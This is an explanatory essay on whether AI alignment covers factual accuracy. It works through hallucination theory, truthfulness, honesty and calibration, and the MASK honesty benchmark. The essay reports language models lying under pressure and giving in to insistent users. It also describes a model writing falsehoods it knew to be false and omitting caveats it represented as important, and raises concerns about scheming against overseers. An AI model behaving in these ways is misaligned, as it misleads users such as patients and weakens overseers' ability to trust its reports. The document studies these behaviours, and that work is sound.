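# Should AI Alignment Include Factual Accuracy?

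## Two things an answer can fail to match: the task and the facts

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, or in keeping with good values. The word "alignment" also refers to a relation between an AI system and a standard it should match, and definitions differ over which standard that is. For a language model, a program that answers questions and follows instructions by producing text, two possible standards are closely related. One is the task, meaning what a request, an instruction or a developer's specification requires. The other is the facts. A fluent, well-organised but false answer matches only the task, and people disagree about whether a false statement about the world by itself makes a model less aligned or just shows a lack of ability, as weak arithmetic or poor Finnish would.

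Whether alignment includes factual accuracy affects which research counts as alignment research. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) groups papers by how they frame alignment. In one group of 17 papers, alignment means reliability in conversation, so a model's replies should be based on fact, not contradict each other, and remain stable over many turns. The researchers assume that users want these properties, but seldom say so. Someone who thinks alignment concerns only what a system is trying to do would not count much of this work as alignment research.

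Developers face the same choice when they report their tests, and in September 2026 two of them chose differently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety report for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, includes a test of factual hallucinations (false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact) in its alignment chapter. It puts HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, under capabilities, meaning what the model knows or can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, has separate chapters for health, hallucinations and alignment. Its alignment chapter does cover deceiving users. One test there sets a task that needs a search tool, withholds the tool, and records how often the model fails to mention the problem. Roughly, OpenAI puts false reports about the model's own work under alignment and false statements about the world under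 hallucinations.

The meaning of a developer's public claims also depends on how "alignment" is defined. OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Its alignment results include a hallucination benchmark on which Astra scored 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for its predecessor (lower is better), but the benchmark appears to measure false claims about the model's own abilities. A customer who took "aligned" as a promise of accuracy about medicine or history would be assuming more than the results support.

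Anthropic's results raise a harder problem of the same kind. On factual questions asked without access to outside sources, Mythos 5.1 declined less often than the earlier Mythos 5 and gave more correct answers, but also more incorrect ones. Its net score was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error. This result bears on alignment only if factual errors count against it, and in that case somebody has to decide how many extra right answers make up for an extra wrong one before saying which model is better aligned.

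### How a language model is made

Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, divide model development into pre-training and a later stage they call alignment. In pre-training, developers run text through the model, often trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjust it to give a higher probability to the token that comes next. The resulting model continues text and does little else on request. Given a long article and an instruction to summarise it, the model would probably continue writing the article.

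Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples or rewards. They first use examples that pair an instruction with a good reply, and training on these makes the reply more likely given the instruction. Tens of thousands of examples can be enough, and sometimes far fewer.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually follows. The model produces several replies to the same request, and people rank them. In an example of Xiao and Zhu's, a user asks how to live in a more environmentally friendly way, and the ranking puts advice to switch to an electric car or a bicycle first and advice to go off-grid last. A second model, the reward model, learns to give scores that reproduce such rankings. For a reply *a* that raters placed above a reply *b*, its training minimises

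−log σ(*R*(*a*) − *R*(*b*)),

where *R* is the score and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity shrinks as the preferred reply's score pulls ahead. The language model then trains to produce replies that score highly. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developers really want.

These objectives favor true answers only to the extent that the original text, the example replies and the raters are right, because none of the objectives measures truth directly.

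One might still expect a model that had trained on nothing but true sentences to produce nothing but true sentences. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that fitting a model to text leads to errors even when the text contains none. Their proof compares writing with an easier job, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half random errors. Any language model can serve as a sorter: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues show that

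rate of errors in the model's output ≳ 2 × rate of sorting mistakes.

The relation is approximate. It holds best when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, and when the model's probabilities are not badly skewed overall, which they argue is usually true after pre-training.

Models seldom misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so knowing other people's birthdays doesn't help a model identify a stranger's, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the theory predicts that a model fresh from pre-training will state false dates for at least a fifth of all the birthdays in that text. A model could avoid errors altogether by always answering "I don't know" or by reciting its training text word for word, but it would then be useless as a general model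 of language.

Pleasing raters also differs from stating truths because raters can reward only what looks right to them. According to *Position* (2026), people say they want accuracy, but when rating they favour the reply that feels right given what they already believe. For example, the typical respondent in a rich country underestimates how many of the world's children have been vaccinated, and a rater with that belief could easily mark down the correct figure. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that raters also prefer replies that agree with them. They often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones too, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), so a plausible fabrication can be rated higher than an admission of ignorance. Still, training on ratings does not necessarily make models less truthful on balance. Kalai and colleagues count it among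 the methods that have reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

### Task and facts as separate relations

Suppose a user asks for a one-sentence biography of the physicist Lise Meitner. An answer can match the task, the facts, both or neither.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **On task** | "Lise Meitner, born in Vienna in 1878, helped to explain nuclear fission." | "Lise Meitner, born in Prague in 1885, won a Nobel Prize for discovering radium." |
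| **Off task** | "Vienna is the capital of Austria." | "Vienna is the capital of Hungary." |

The invented biography matches the user's request in length, subject and tone. In a similar real case, in May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a plausible title and a date, but no two answers agreed and none had the right title or year. The pre-trained model that continues an article when it should summarise it can fail the opposite way, by adding only true sentences when the user wanted a summary.

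The table defines the task narrowly, counting an answer as on task if it is the kind of text the request describes. But most people who ask for a biography want a true one, and if they discovered the invention, they would say they had not got what they asked for. People disagree about whether that unspoken wish is part of the task. Xiao and Zhu want models to be "accurate in following instructions" and also to be truthful.

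Sometimes the request itself makes a factual error a failure at the task too. Kalai and colleagues asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer in day-and-month form only if it knew. On three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The answers followed the format, but the model broke the instruction to answer only if it knew, so it failed at the task even on the thin notion.

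### The dosage case

Suppose a patient asks an assistant for the maximum daily dose of a medicine. The correct figure is eight tablets, but the assistant answers twelve. This false answer could do serious harm, and it could have quite different causes.

The model may believe the figure, in the sense that it represents twelve as the true maximum and would give twelve however anyone phrased the question. Perhaps its training text included a web page with a misprint. The patient wants the right number, and apart from this mistaken belief, nothing in the model's training or instructions would lead it to give a wrong one.

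A model may also have the correct information but give in to an insistent user. The assistant first answers eight. The patient replies that a friend takes twelve, then repeats it with some irritation, and the assistant agrees that twelve is fine. This is sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of the truth. Anthropic's June 2026 summary of alignment results for Claude Sonnet 5 reports improvements in hallucination and sycophancy in the same sentence, though a hallucinating model may lack the information that a sycophantic one withholds.

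A third possibility is a guess with unwarranted confidence. Say that the model gives equal weight to eight, ten and twelve, picks twelve, and states it as fact. A well-calibrated model, one whose stated confidence matches how often it is right, would have hedged or sent the patient to a pharmacist. Kalai and colleagues argue that such guessing persists because tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that marking, a guess with a one-in-three chance of being right scores a third of a point on average, which is more than the model would get for admitting uncertainty. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account of the same work, argues for changing the main tests themselves, because adding a few that give credit for caution would leave the incentive to guess in place. Models may also be able to tell their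 guesses from their beliefs. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that larger models can judge fairly well, on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, how likely their own answers are to be right.

In another variant, the model has the correct figure, but its developer has used the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation, to tell it to give the wrong one. The answer now matches the developer's task but fails the patient's, so whether it is "on task" depends on whose task is meant. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more likely than its recent models to follow system prompts that asked it to assert claims it knew to be false, when it judged the harm to be low. Giving a patient the wrong maximum dose is hardly low-harm, so the finding doesn't show what Mythos 5.1 would do in this case.

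Finally, the patient may be writing a novel and ask for a line in which a muddled uncle gets the dose wrong. The assistant has the uncle announce that twelve tablets a day is the limit. As in the other variants, the line contradicts the leaflet in the box, but here the correct figure would not have met the request. Anthropic lists honesty among its priorities in the constitution that sets out how its Claude models should behave, but the passage on truthfulness that *Model Integrity and Character* quotes from it covers only what Claude "sincerely asserts". Lines written for a character are not sincere assertions. Anthropic calls them "performative assertions", and *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* gives the examples of playing devil's advocate or another character.

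## Accuracy, truthfulness, honesty and calibration

In the dosage case the patient hears "twelve" from a model with a mistaken belief, from one that gives in to an insistent user and from one that guesses. Comparing the reply with the leaflet can't tell these models apart. For that, one has to know what the model believes as well as what it states. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, built their proposal for rules on AI speech around this difference. They defined three properties, each a condition on every statement *S*:

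- Truthful: if the system states *S*, then *S* is true.
- Honest: if the system states *S*, then it believes *S*.
- Undeluded: if the system believes *S*, then *S* is true.

A system that is honest and has no false beliefs must be truthful, because it states only what it believes, and what it believes is true. Every false statement therefore comes from a false belief or a lack of honesty. The model that learned a misprint has a false belief. The models that give in to the patient or obey the developer are dishonest. On a strict reading, the model that gives equal weight to eight, ten and twelve is also dishonest, because it states twelve without believing it, though most people would hesitate to call that a lie.

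| The model believes | It tells the patient | True? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight | "Eight" | Yes | Yes |
| Twelve | "Twelve" | No | Yes |
| Eight | "Twelve" | No | No |
| Twelve | "Eight" | Yes | No |
| Eight | "Ask a pharmacist" | States no dose | Yes |

The model that believes twelve but says "eight" to mislead the patient tells the truth by accident. Evans and colleagues think a fully truthful system is almost guaranteed to be honest, and this case suggests why. If a system kept saying things it did not believe, its statements would all be true only if its belief was false every time. The definitions make sense only for sincere assertions, so they don't cover the line written for the novelist's muddled uncle.

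### Declining to answer

Evans and colleagues point out that a system that believes nothing and states nothing is truthful, honest and undeluded. Such a system is also useless, and the property it lacks is factual accuracy. If accuracy is the share of factual questions a model answers correctly, and "I don't know" doesn't count as correct, then a model that always declines to answer has an accuracy of zero but never violates truthfulness. Evans and colleagues compare truthfulness and accuracy to soundness and completeness in logic, where a sound system proves only truths and a complete one proves every truth.

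Real models trade accuracy against avoiding falsehoods. Suppose that of 100 questions, one model answers 70 correctly and 25 incorrectly and declines 5, while a second answers 40 correctly and 10 incorrectly and declines 50. The first is far more accurate, but it states two and a half times as many falsehoods. Claude Fable 5 had a profile rather like the first model's in June 2026. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on its release, it came first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, but only 15th on a measure of how often a model declines instead of answering wrongly when it lacks the right answer. It still led the overall index, which balances the two measures.

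No useful system can avoid every falsehood, so Evans and colleagues propose a weaker rule against "negligent" ones. A statement breaks the rule if it was unacceptably likely to be false and an AI system at the time could feasibly have recognised this. The judgement depends on what information the system had, not on why it made the statement. A model whose only source on the medicine contained the misprint might be blameless. If the model could have found the manufacturer's leaflet with a quick search, the same honest error could well be negligent.

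### Calibration

Truthfulness and honesty, as defined above, treat a statement as something a system either makes or doesn't make. But a model can also say how sure it is. It is calibrated if, for every level of confidence *p* that it states,

P(the answer is true | stated confidence = *p*) = *p*.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with a stated confidence of 80%, and 60 are right. A calibrated model would get about 80 right, so this one is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If each answer independently had an 80% chance of being right, the number of right answers would usually fall within about four of 80, and 60 is five standard deviations below 80.

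The model could fix this without learning anything, by stating 60% where it now states 80%. It would then be perfectly calibrated at that level, but its accuracy would still be 60%. Even a model with no information about which statements in a list are true can be perfectly calibrated. If half of them are true, it can assign 50% to each, but this doesn't help the user tell which ones are true.

Whether the overconfident model is also dishonest depends on its internal confidence. If it internally represents its answers as 80% likely to be correct, its stated confidence is honest but too high. If it represents them as 60% likely but states 80% because raters prefer confident replies, it misreports its confidence. The 100 answers look the same in both cases, but a developer would need to correct the model's estimates in the first case and how it reports them in the second.

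Calibration and truthfulness can also conflict, depending on what counts as a falsehood. A perfectly calibrated model that gives answers like "eight, I'm 80% sure" about many medicines will name the wrong figure a fifth of the time. The model is untruthful if the figure itself counts as its statement, but it may have said nothing false if it claimed only that the figure was probably right. Evans and colleagues include calibration in what they call broad truthfulness, along with being clear and not using true statements to mislead, but they set this notion aside as too vague to enforce. Under their rule on negligence, however, they allow that a claim more likely true than not could still be unacceptable if the system made it with much more confidence than it deserved.

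### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

Tests of factual questions cannot distinguish a dishonest model from an ignorant one, because both give wrong answers. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that can. MASK stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%.

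The model first receives a pressure prompt, a human-written prompt that gives it a reason to state something false. It might have to draft a press statement for an organisation that the truth would embarrass, continue a draft that already contains a falsehood, or defend a false claim it has just made. Ren and colleagues left out obvious fiction, where a false statement would deceive nobody, and prompts that cite supposed new evidence, which might change what the model believes.

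The researchers then ask about the same proposition three times in neutral terms, under a system prompt that reads only "You are a helpful assistant." For yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions. If the replies agree, they count as the model's belief. If they conflict, or the model doesn't know, the researchers record that it has no belief. (Some examples put the relevant facts in the prompt itself, and there they skip this step.)

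Another language model reads each reply and records which answer, if any, the tested model commits to. A hedge such as "Some people say" counts as no commitment. A program then measures honesty by comparing the tested model's statement under pressure with its belief, and accuracy by comparing that belief with the truth. The researchers also labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels agreed with the automated ones 86.4% of the time on whether the model had lied.

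"Accuracy" here is a property of beliefs, close to what Evans and colleagues call being undeluded. If the correct answer is eight, an assistant that believes eight but tells the patient twelve would count as accurate and dishonest on MASK, and as wrong on an ordinary quiz.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 widely used models, including these (all figures are percentages of examples):

| Model | Lied | Explicitly honest | Accurate belief |
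|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6 | 47.6 | 82.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0 | 21.6 | 72.1 |
| Grok 2 | 63.0 | 14.2 | 72.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 24.7 | 28.7 | 40.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1 | 13.9 | 23.0 |

Grok 2 and Llama 3.1 405B had almost the same accuracy, yet Grok 2 lied more than twice as often. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was explicitly honest more often than any other model on the full list, though still in fewer than half the examples.

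The headline honesty score is the share of examples in which a model does not lie, so a model can raise its score by evading or by having no consistent belief. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, therefore scores 86.9%, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 73.4%. Like the silent system, it avoids lying mostly without being honest. In 73% of examples it was neither honest nor lying, because it evaded the matter or had no consistent belief to contradict.

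In the best-known result, Ren and colleagues compared the honesty and accuracy of 27 models with the amount of computation used to train them. They used rank correlation, which is 100% when two rankings agree completely and −100% when one reverses the other. Training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. Some of the negative correlation could arise simply because larger models know more and so have more beliefs to contradict. When the researchers dropped the examples in which a model had no belief, the correlation with honesty weakened but stayed negative. It disappeared when they also required a model to avoid lying in ten runs of the same prompt. A post on the Alignment Forum, also called *The MASK Benchmark*, concludes more cautiously that honesty does not improve with scale, and leaves open whether it gets worse.

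A model's honesty can also change while its knowledge stays much the same. Ren and colleagues raised the honesty score of Llama 2 7B by 12.2 percentage points by instructing it in the system prompt to be honest and truthful. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a larger gain from pushing a model's internal activity, as it runs, in a direction associated with honest answers. The best version of this method raised the MASK score of Llama 3.3 70B from 53.6% to 81.2%. Neither method teaches a model any of the facts covered by the test.

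### Results for 2026 models

Some recent models score much higher. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, which summarises a system card that Anthropic published in April 2026, reports MASK honesty rates of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b but only about 45% for Code World Model. Comparisons between the reports are rough because Anthropic counts every reply that doesn't contradict the model's belief, while the Code World Model figure is the share of "honest responses", which may leave out evasions.

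Mythos 5.1 is the clearest recent case of honesty and accuracy moving separately. Its factual score was about level with Mythos 5's and higher than every other Claude model's, but Anthropic found it less honest on MASK than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. When instructed by a system prompt, it wrote falsehoods such as that the moon landing was faked and that aliens built the pyramids. Its chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model produces before it replies, identified these claims as false, so more factual knowledge would not have prevented them.

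A MASK score may not predict how well a model deceives in other settings. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compares the scores of 12 models with their success as the imposter in a game of deception. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini scored high on honesty but still won about as often as the average imposter. The paper presents this as a single exploratory data point. Winning also takes skill, which a model may have whether or not it would lie to a user.

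### What a model believes

All these honesty scores depend on a language model having beliefs that researchers can identify. Ren and colleagues treat a belief as an answer that stays the same across related questions when nothing pushes the model to say otherwise. A model that believes Paris is the capital of France should name Paris when asked for the capital, and should also give directions to Paris when a traveller asks how to get to the French capital. Ren and colleagues cite research in which models used a stored fact consistently across different prompts, and work that found structured representations of time and space inside Llama 2. In their own data, larger models passed the consistency checks more often.

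In 2021, it was unclear whether systems like GPT-3 had beliefs at all. Evans and colleagues suggested that year that a good method of assigning beliefs should predict what a system does in situations where it acts competently, and that the beliefs should correspond naturally to the computations behind its behaviour. MASK tests something like the predictive part over a handful of questions, but does not examine the computations.

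One objection is that a neutral question is still a prompt, and the reply may reflect what the model has learned that a helpful assistant should say. Suppose a company trains its assistant to answer "twelve" whenever anyone asks about the medicine, but the model still uses the correct figure for other tasks, such as checking a prescription for errors. Neutral questions would all yield "twelve", so MASK would classify the model as honest but mistaken. Asking several times would not reveal the problem, because it only detects inconsistent answers.

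After GPT-4o had replied under pressure, Ren and colleagues removed the pressure and asked it whether it had lied. Its answers matched their labels in 83.6% of the cases where it had been clearly honest or dishonest. This gives the labels some support, although a model that hid its belief when asked the neutral questions could also hide it when asked whether it had lied. Reasoning text is harder to fake, and Mythos 5.1's matched its elicited beliefs. But Anthropic also found that model to be among the most capable it had tested at controlling what its reasoning text contains.

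Anthropic has used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into a plain-language description, mainly on conversations with an early version of Mythos 5.1 that monitoring had flagged. In some of these, the model internally represented a caveat as important and then left it out of its reply. Such a reply could be entirely truthful and honest under the definitions of Evans and colleagues, which cover only what a system states, and MASK doesn't count omissions either. But it would still serve a patient badly if it said "eight" and left out the warning about liver disease.

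Even if researchers knew exactly what a model believed, they would still have to decide whether it meant what it wrote. Ren and colleagues' definition of lying requires an intention that someone accept the statement as true. They built this intention into the scenarios and did not check for it in each reply. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) used the original MASK questions with a similar definition of lying. Its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* instead reports results on "MASK-Rectified", whose grading does not count a reply as a lie if the model is obviously role-playing and aware of it. Grok 4.6 was dishonest in 1.90% of cases and Grok 4.5 in 0.67%.

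The change is reasonable in principle, since acting isn't lying, but it gives the grader a lot of discretion. When Mythos 5.1 writes that aliens built the pyramids because its system prompt calls for it, a lenient grader could treat the text as a performance, while a reader who sees the text without the prompt could take it as fact. Scores from the two versions of the test therefore aren't comparable.

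Evans and colleagues take these difficulties as a reason to hold AI systems to truthfulness first, with honesty as at most one part of the standard. An inspector can compare a statement with the world without determining what the model believes. They also worry that a system that gains from stating falsehoods, and is penalized only for dishonesty, could satisfy both incentives by believing the falsehoods, which they call strategic delusion. A seller of the medicine could train a model until it believed that twelve was the maximum dose, and it would then pass any test of honesty.

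They add an example about a company whose spokesperson says something she believes but her colleagues know is false. People would say that the company lied, though she did not. An AI system assembled from many models could mislead people in the same way, even if no single part said anything it disbelieved. For such cases, Evans and colleagues define an AI "lie" without mentioning belief, as a falsehood strongly selected to benefit the speaker, with little or no effort to make it true. A model that learned during training to say whatever pleases users could "lie" in this sense under pressure from the patient, even if it had no beliefs, while the misprint would still be an ordinary error.

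### When "honesty" includes accuracy

Developers have often used the word "honesty" more loosely. In 2023 Anthropic described its honesty evaluations as tests of whether models were "providing accurate and factual information". Ren and colleagues criticise this definition because a model can improve on such tests just by knowing more. For the same reason, they object to treating TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, as a measure of honesty. Larger models at first did worse on it because they had picked up more of the misconceptions, but still larger ones did better. Neither change shows that models became more or less willing to say what they disbelieved.

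A test of knowledge labelled "honesty" can rank a less honest model above a more honest one. Grok 2 held accurate beliefs on 72.5% of MASK examples and Llama 2 13B on 40.1%, but under pressure Llama 2 13B was explicitly honest twice as often as Grok 2. Ren and colleagues see a risk of "safetywashing" in this kind of error, where a company presents a gain in capability as a gain in safety. The opposite mistake is to accuse a model of dishonesty for repeating a misprint that it believes.

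The loose usage makes some sense. A wrong dose harms a patient who relies on an assistant, whatever the model believed, and people do blame a speaker who states as fact something they never bothered to check. But that fault is already called negligence or poor calibration, and a developer can test for both without calling them dishonesty. Anthropic's 2026 report on Mythos 5.1 discusses factual errors and MASK under one heading, "Honesty and hallucinations", but gives each its own score. An average would have hidden that the model's honesty fell while its factual score barely moved.

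### What "consistency with the facts" could demand

Someone who wants an aligned model to be consistent with the facts could mean any of these properties, which require different behaviour. For example, an assistant might be asked for the maximum doses of 1,000 medicines. It has firm beliefs about 900 of them, of which 890 are correct and ten are misprints it has learned. For each of the other 100, it considers three figures equally likely, and one of them is correct.

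If the assistant must be accurate, it should guess whenever it is unsure. It will then get about 33 more answers right, for a total of 923, but give 67 more patients a wrong dose. If it must be truthful, it should decline the 100 questions it is unsure about, and its only false statements will be the ten that repeat misprints. To avoid those too, it would have to check its beliefs against the leaflets or decline many questions that it could have answered correctly.

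Honesty requires only that the assistant state the doses it believes and not pretend to know the rest. A calibrated assistant could answer all 1,000 questions if it stated about 99% confidence in its firm beliefs and about 33% in its guesses. It would then be perfectly calibrated but would still tell ten patients, with 99% confidence, to take the wrong dose.

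## Which definitions of alignment cover a factual error

Researchers use "alignment" for several different relations, so whether the calibrated assistant's ten wrong doses make it less aligned depends on the definition. We can test each definition against the variants of the dosage case, in which the assistant says "twelve" because it learned a misprint, because it gave in to an insistent patient, because it guessed, because its developer told it to, or because a novelist wanted a line for a muddled uncle.

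### Trying to do what someone wants

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2018 that an AI system is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Evans and colleagues start from this definition, sometimes called intent alignment, when they compare alignment with truthfulness. They note that a system with the right intentions may still fail to help because it is incompetent.

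The assistant that learned the misprint counts as aligned under intent alignment, because it is trying to tell the patient the maximum dose and is wrong about what the maximum is. An observer who knows the right figure could also describe it as trying to tell the patient to take twelve tablets, which the patient doesn't want. Philosophers call the first description *de dicto* and the second *de re*. Intent alignment uses the first, so correcting the misprint would make the assistant more useful but not more aligned.

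If the assistant knows that the answer is eight but gives in to pressure, it is normally misaligned, because it is trying to placate the patient. The exception is if it sincerely believes that the patient wants agreement more than a correct dose. It is then still trying to do what the patient wants, and under intent alignment a mistake about what the patient wants is no more a sign of misalignment than a mistake about medicine. A capable assistant is unlikely to believe this, though, since few people who ask for a maximum dose would rather have agreement than safety.

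The guess is harder to judge. If the assistant can tell that it is guessing and knows that the patient would want to be told, then it isn't trying to do what the patient wants when it states twelve as fact. If it can't tell its guesses from its knowledge, it still counts as aligned, for the same reason as the assistant with the misprint. When the developer orders the false answer, the assistant is aligned if the developer counts as the operator and misaligned if the patient does.

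Intent alignment applies only to systems that have intentions in some meaningful sense. As Evans and colleagues point out, even a simple tool can be truthful. A printed table of doses has no intentions, so the concept of intent alignment doesn't apply to it, but its entries are still true or false.

In *Position*, their 2026 paper on the competing meanings of "alignment", Jha, Svarc and Bagiński describe a related ideal that they call Takeover Avoidance. On this view, a system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. Its proponents mainly fear that a very capable system could pursue its own objectives and escape human control. A model that repeats a misprint isn't optimising for undesirable effects, so its error doesn't count as misalignment.

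From this point of view, a gain in factual accuracy could be a step backwards for alignment. Jha and colleagues explain that researchers worried about an AI takeover may object to lower hallucination rates unless other safeguards come with them, because a system that understands its situation better could also scheme better against the people overseeing it.

### Producing good results

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing in the 2000s shaped early work on the risks of advanced AI, defines AI alignment much more broadly, as the study of how to develop sufficiently advanced AI systems so that running them produces good outcomes in the real world. This definition describes a field of research, but it extends naturally to a single system, which is aligned to the extent that running it produces good outcomes.

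If a patient takes twelve tablets and falls ill, the outcome is equally bad whether the assistant was mistaken, weak-willed, guessing or obedient. Under Yudkowsky's definition, all four answers are therefore failures of alignment, but only because of the harm. The definition doesn't cover a false answer if the patient reads the leaflet and safely takes eight tablets instead, though it does cover a true answer that helps someone take a deliberate overdose.

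Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, objects to inferring misalignment from bad outcomes, because an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to cause none. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. The system would have seemed aligned given what people knew and wanted then. If transformers later contributed to severe harm, the system would count as misaligned in retrospect under a test based on consequences, and it is unclear how long one would have to wait for a final verdict. Negligence law avoids this problem by judging an act on what was knowable at the time. Großmann recommends the same for alignment, with the target fixed in advance.

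Another of Großmann's examples may matter more to the question of factual accuracy. An AI system helps a drug company improve how a protein binds, which seems harmless. But a pathogen in the wild relies on a closely related interaction, so the same work could also help someone do harm. Nobody knows this, but whether the system should have helped depends on it. If alignment requires good consequences, a system needs accurate beliefs to act in an aligned way, even when it makes no factual statements.

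Jha and colleagues describe two more ideals that concern results. Under Task Reliability, a system is aligned if it does what we want it to do, and misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short of "the maximally competent outputs in at least one respect". Their examples are training an image model to describe pictures accurately and training a language model to hallucinate less. The misprint clearly counts as misalignment under this definition, because the most competent answer was eight.

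Some of the definition's other implications are less attractive. An assistant that doesn't know the dose and sends the patient to a pharmacist is also misaligned in one respect, because it doesn't give the most competent answer. If it guesses and happens to say "eight", the correct dose, its answer meets the standard. And because Jha and colleagues equate the standard with the developer's intentions, an assistant that gives the incorrect answer "twelve" on the developer's orders is doing what it should.

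Social Judiciousness is the ideal of people concerned with misinformation, inequality or addictive design. A system fails to meet this ideal if its outputs, in the setting where people use it, create or worsen an undesirable trend in society. A wrong answer given to one patient is hardly a trend, but the same misprint repeated to millions might be. Jha and colleagues list unreliable training data and malicious use among the sources of such failures, so both the misprint and the developer's order could count as failures on a large enough scale.

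### Helpful, honest and harmless

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) defines an AI system as aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless, a standard from Anthropic that many developers use. According to the paper's notes on honesty, the system should, at the most basic level, give accurate information. It should also be calibrated and honest about its own abilities, and imitating the replies of a humble expert is not enough for the latter. The assistant with the misprint fails by these notes because it did not give accurate information.

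An appendix to the same paper supports a different verdict. Askell and colleagues describe alignment there as how similarly two agents rank outcomes. Two agents are maximally aligned if one desires only that the other's desires be satisfied. A footnote adds that such an agent can still act against the other's desires, because it is mistaken about those desires or about the world, or because it can't carry out what it intends. The appendix defines honesty as always trying to avoid deceiving people and to "always try to convey accurate information". An assistant that believes the misprint can fully meet that definition.

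The two versions differ by little more than the word "try", but the main text counts an error caused by the misprint as a failure of alignment and the appendix does not. Askell and colleagues call the three criteria simple and memorable but also subtle and ambiguous, so the appendix is probably the better guide to what they meant by alignment itself. The main text is closer to what a developer can measure, since it is much easier to compare an answer with a leaflet than to establish what a model was trying to do.

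They also explain why honesty is on the list. People value honesty, so a fully helpful and harmless system would already be honest, and listing it separately is useful mainly because it deserves special attention. If people did not value honesty even on reflection, an aligned system would presumably not be honest. Accuracy is therefore part of alignment only to the extent that people want it.

The developer's order creates what Askell and colleagues call a conflict between agents. Two people always have some conflicting desires, so a single system is very unlikely to be maximally aligned with both. An assistant that tells a patient "twelve" when instructed to serves the developer against the patient's interests, and calling it simply "aligned" or "misaligned" doesn't show whose interests it serves.

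OpenAI researchers used the same three criteria in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In a passage that Jha and colleagues quote, they wrote that language models can produce outputs that are "untruthful, toxic, or simply not helpful to the user", and concluded that these models "are not aligned with their users". The passage does not exclude untruths that a model believes. Jha and colleagues class this use of "aligned" as a form of Task Reliability, because the standard is whether the model's observable behaviour matches what its users or developers want.

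### From instructions to values

"What people want" is ambiguous. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things an AI system could align with: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests or values. Under the first two definitions, an aligned agent does what a person instructs or intends. An agent that tries and fails does not meet them, so these definitions cover the misprint, unlike intent alignment. The patient asked for the maximum dose and intended to learn it, but the assistant stated something else.

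Researchers largely agree that systems should not follow instructions too literally. Gabriel gives the example of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. A literal reading does little harm when someone asks a plain factual question, because a person who wants to know the maximum dose usually asks for it explicitly. The remaining alignment targets differ more in how they would have a system respond to the insistent patient.

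A person's revealed preferences are the ones their choices show. A patient who argues with "eight" and thanks the assistant for "twelve" reveals a preference for twelve, so by this standard the sycophantic answer is the aligned one. Ideal preferences are roughly those the patient would have with full information and a clear head. The patient would then prefer eight, because nobody who understood the risk would prefer the higher figure.

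The truth usually serves a person's interests, but not always. Suppose the safe limit for a drug is eight tablets, and a patient always takes a third more than the limit he is told. If the assistant says "eight", he will take more than ten, but if it says "six", he will take eight. The false answer protects his health better. Whether it also fits the right values depends on what those values are, since someone who cares only about welfare may approve of the lie, while someone who thinks people have a right to the truth about their own treatment will object. A definition in terms of interests therefore can't make factual accuracy a strict requirement, though in practice false medical information will nearly always be bad for people.

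### The gap between an objective and its proxy

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) defines the alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and the proxy that developers use in training. The definition does not mention intentions or values. In one of the paper's examples, a program learns to detect cows from pictures that all show cows in grassy fields. It may learn to recognise the grass and then fail to find a cow standing on sand. This error is purely factual, but it is a failure of alignment under this definition because success on the training pictures was a poor proxy for recognising cows.

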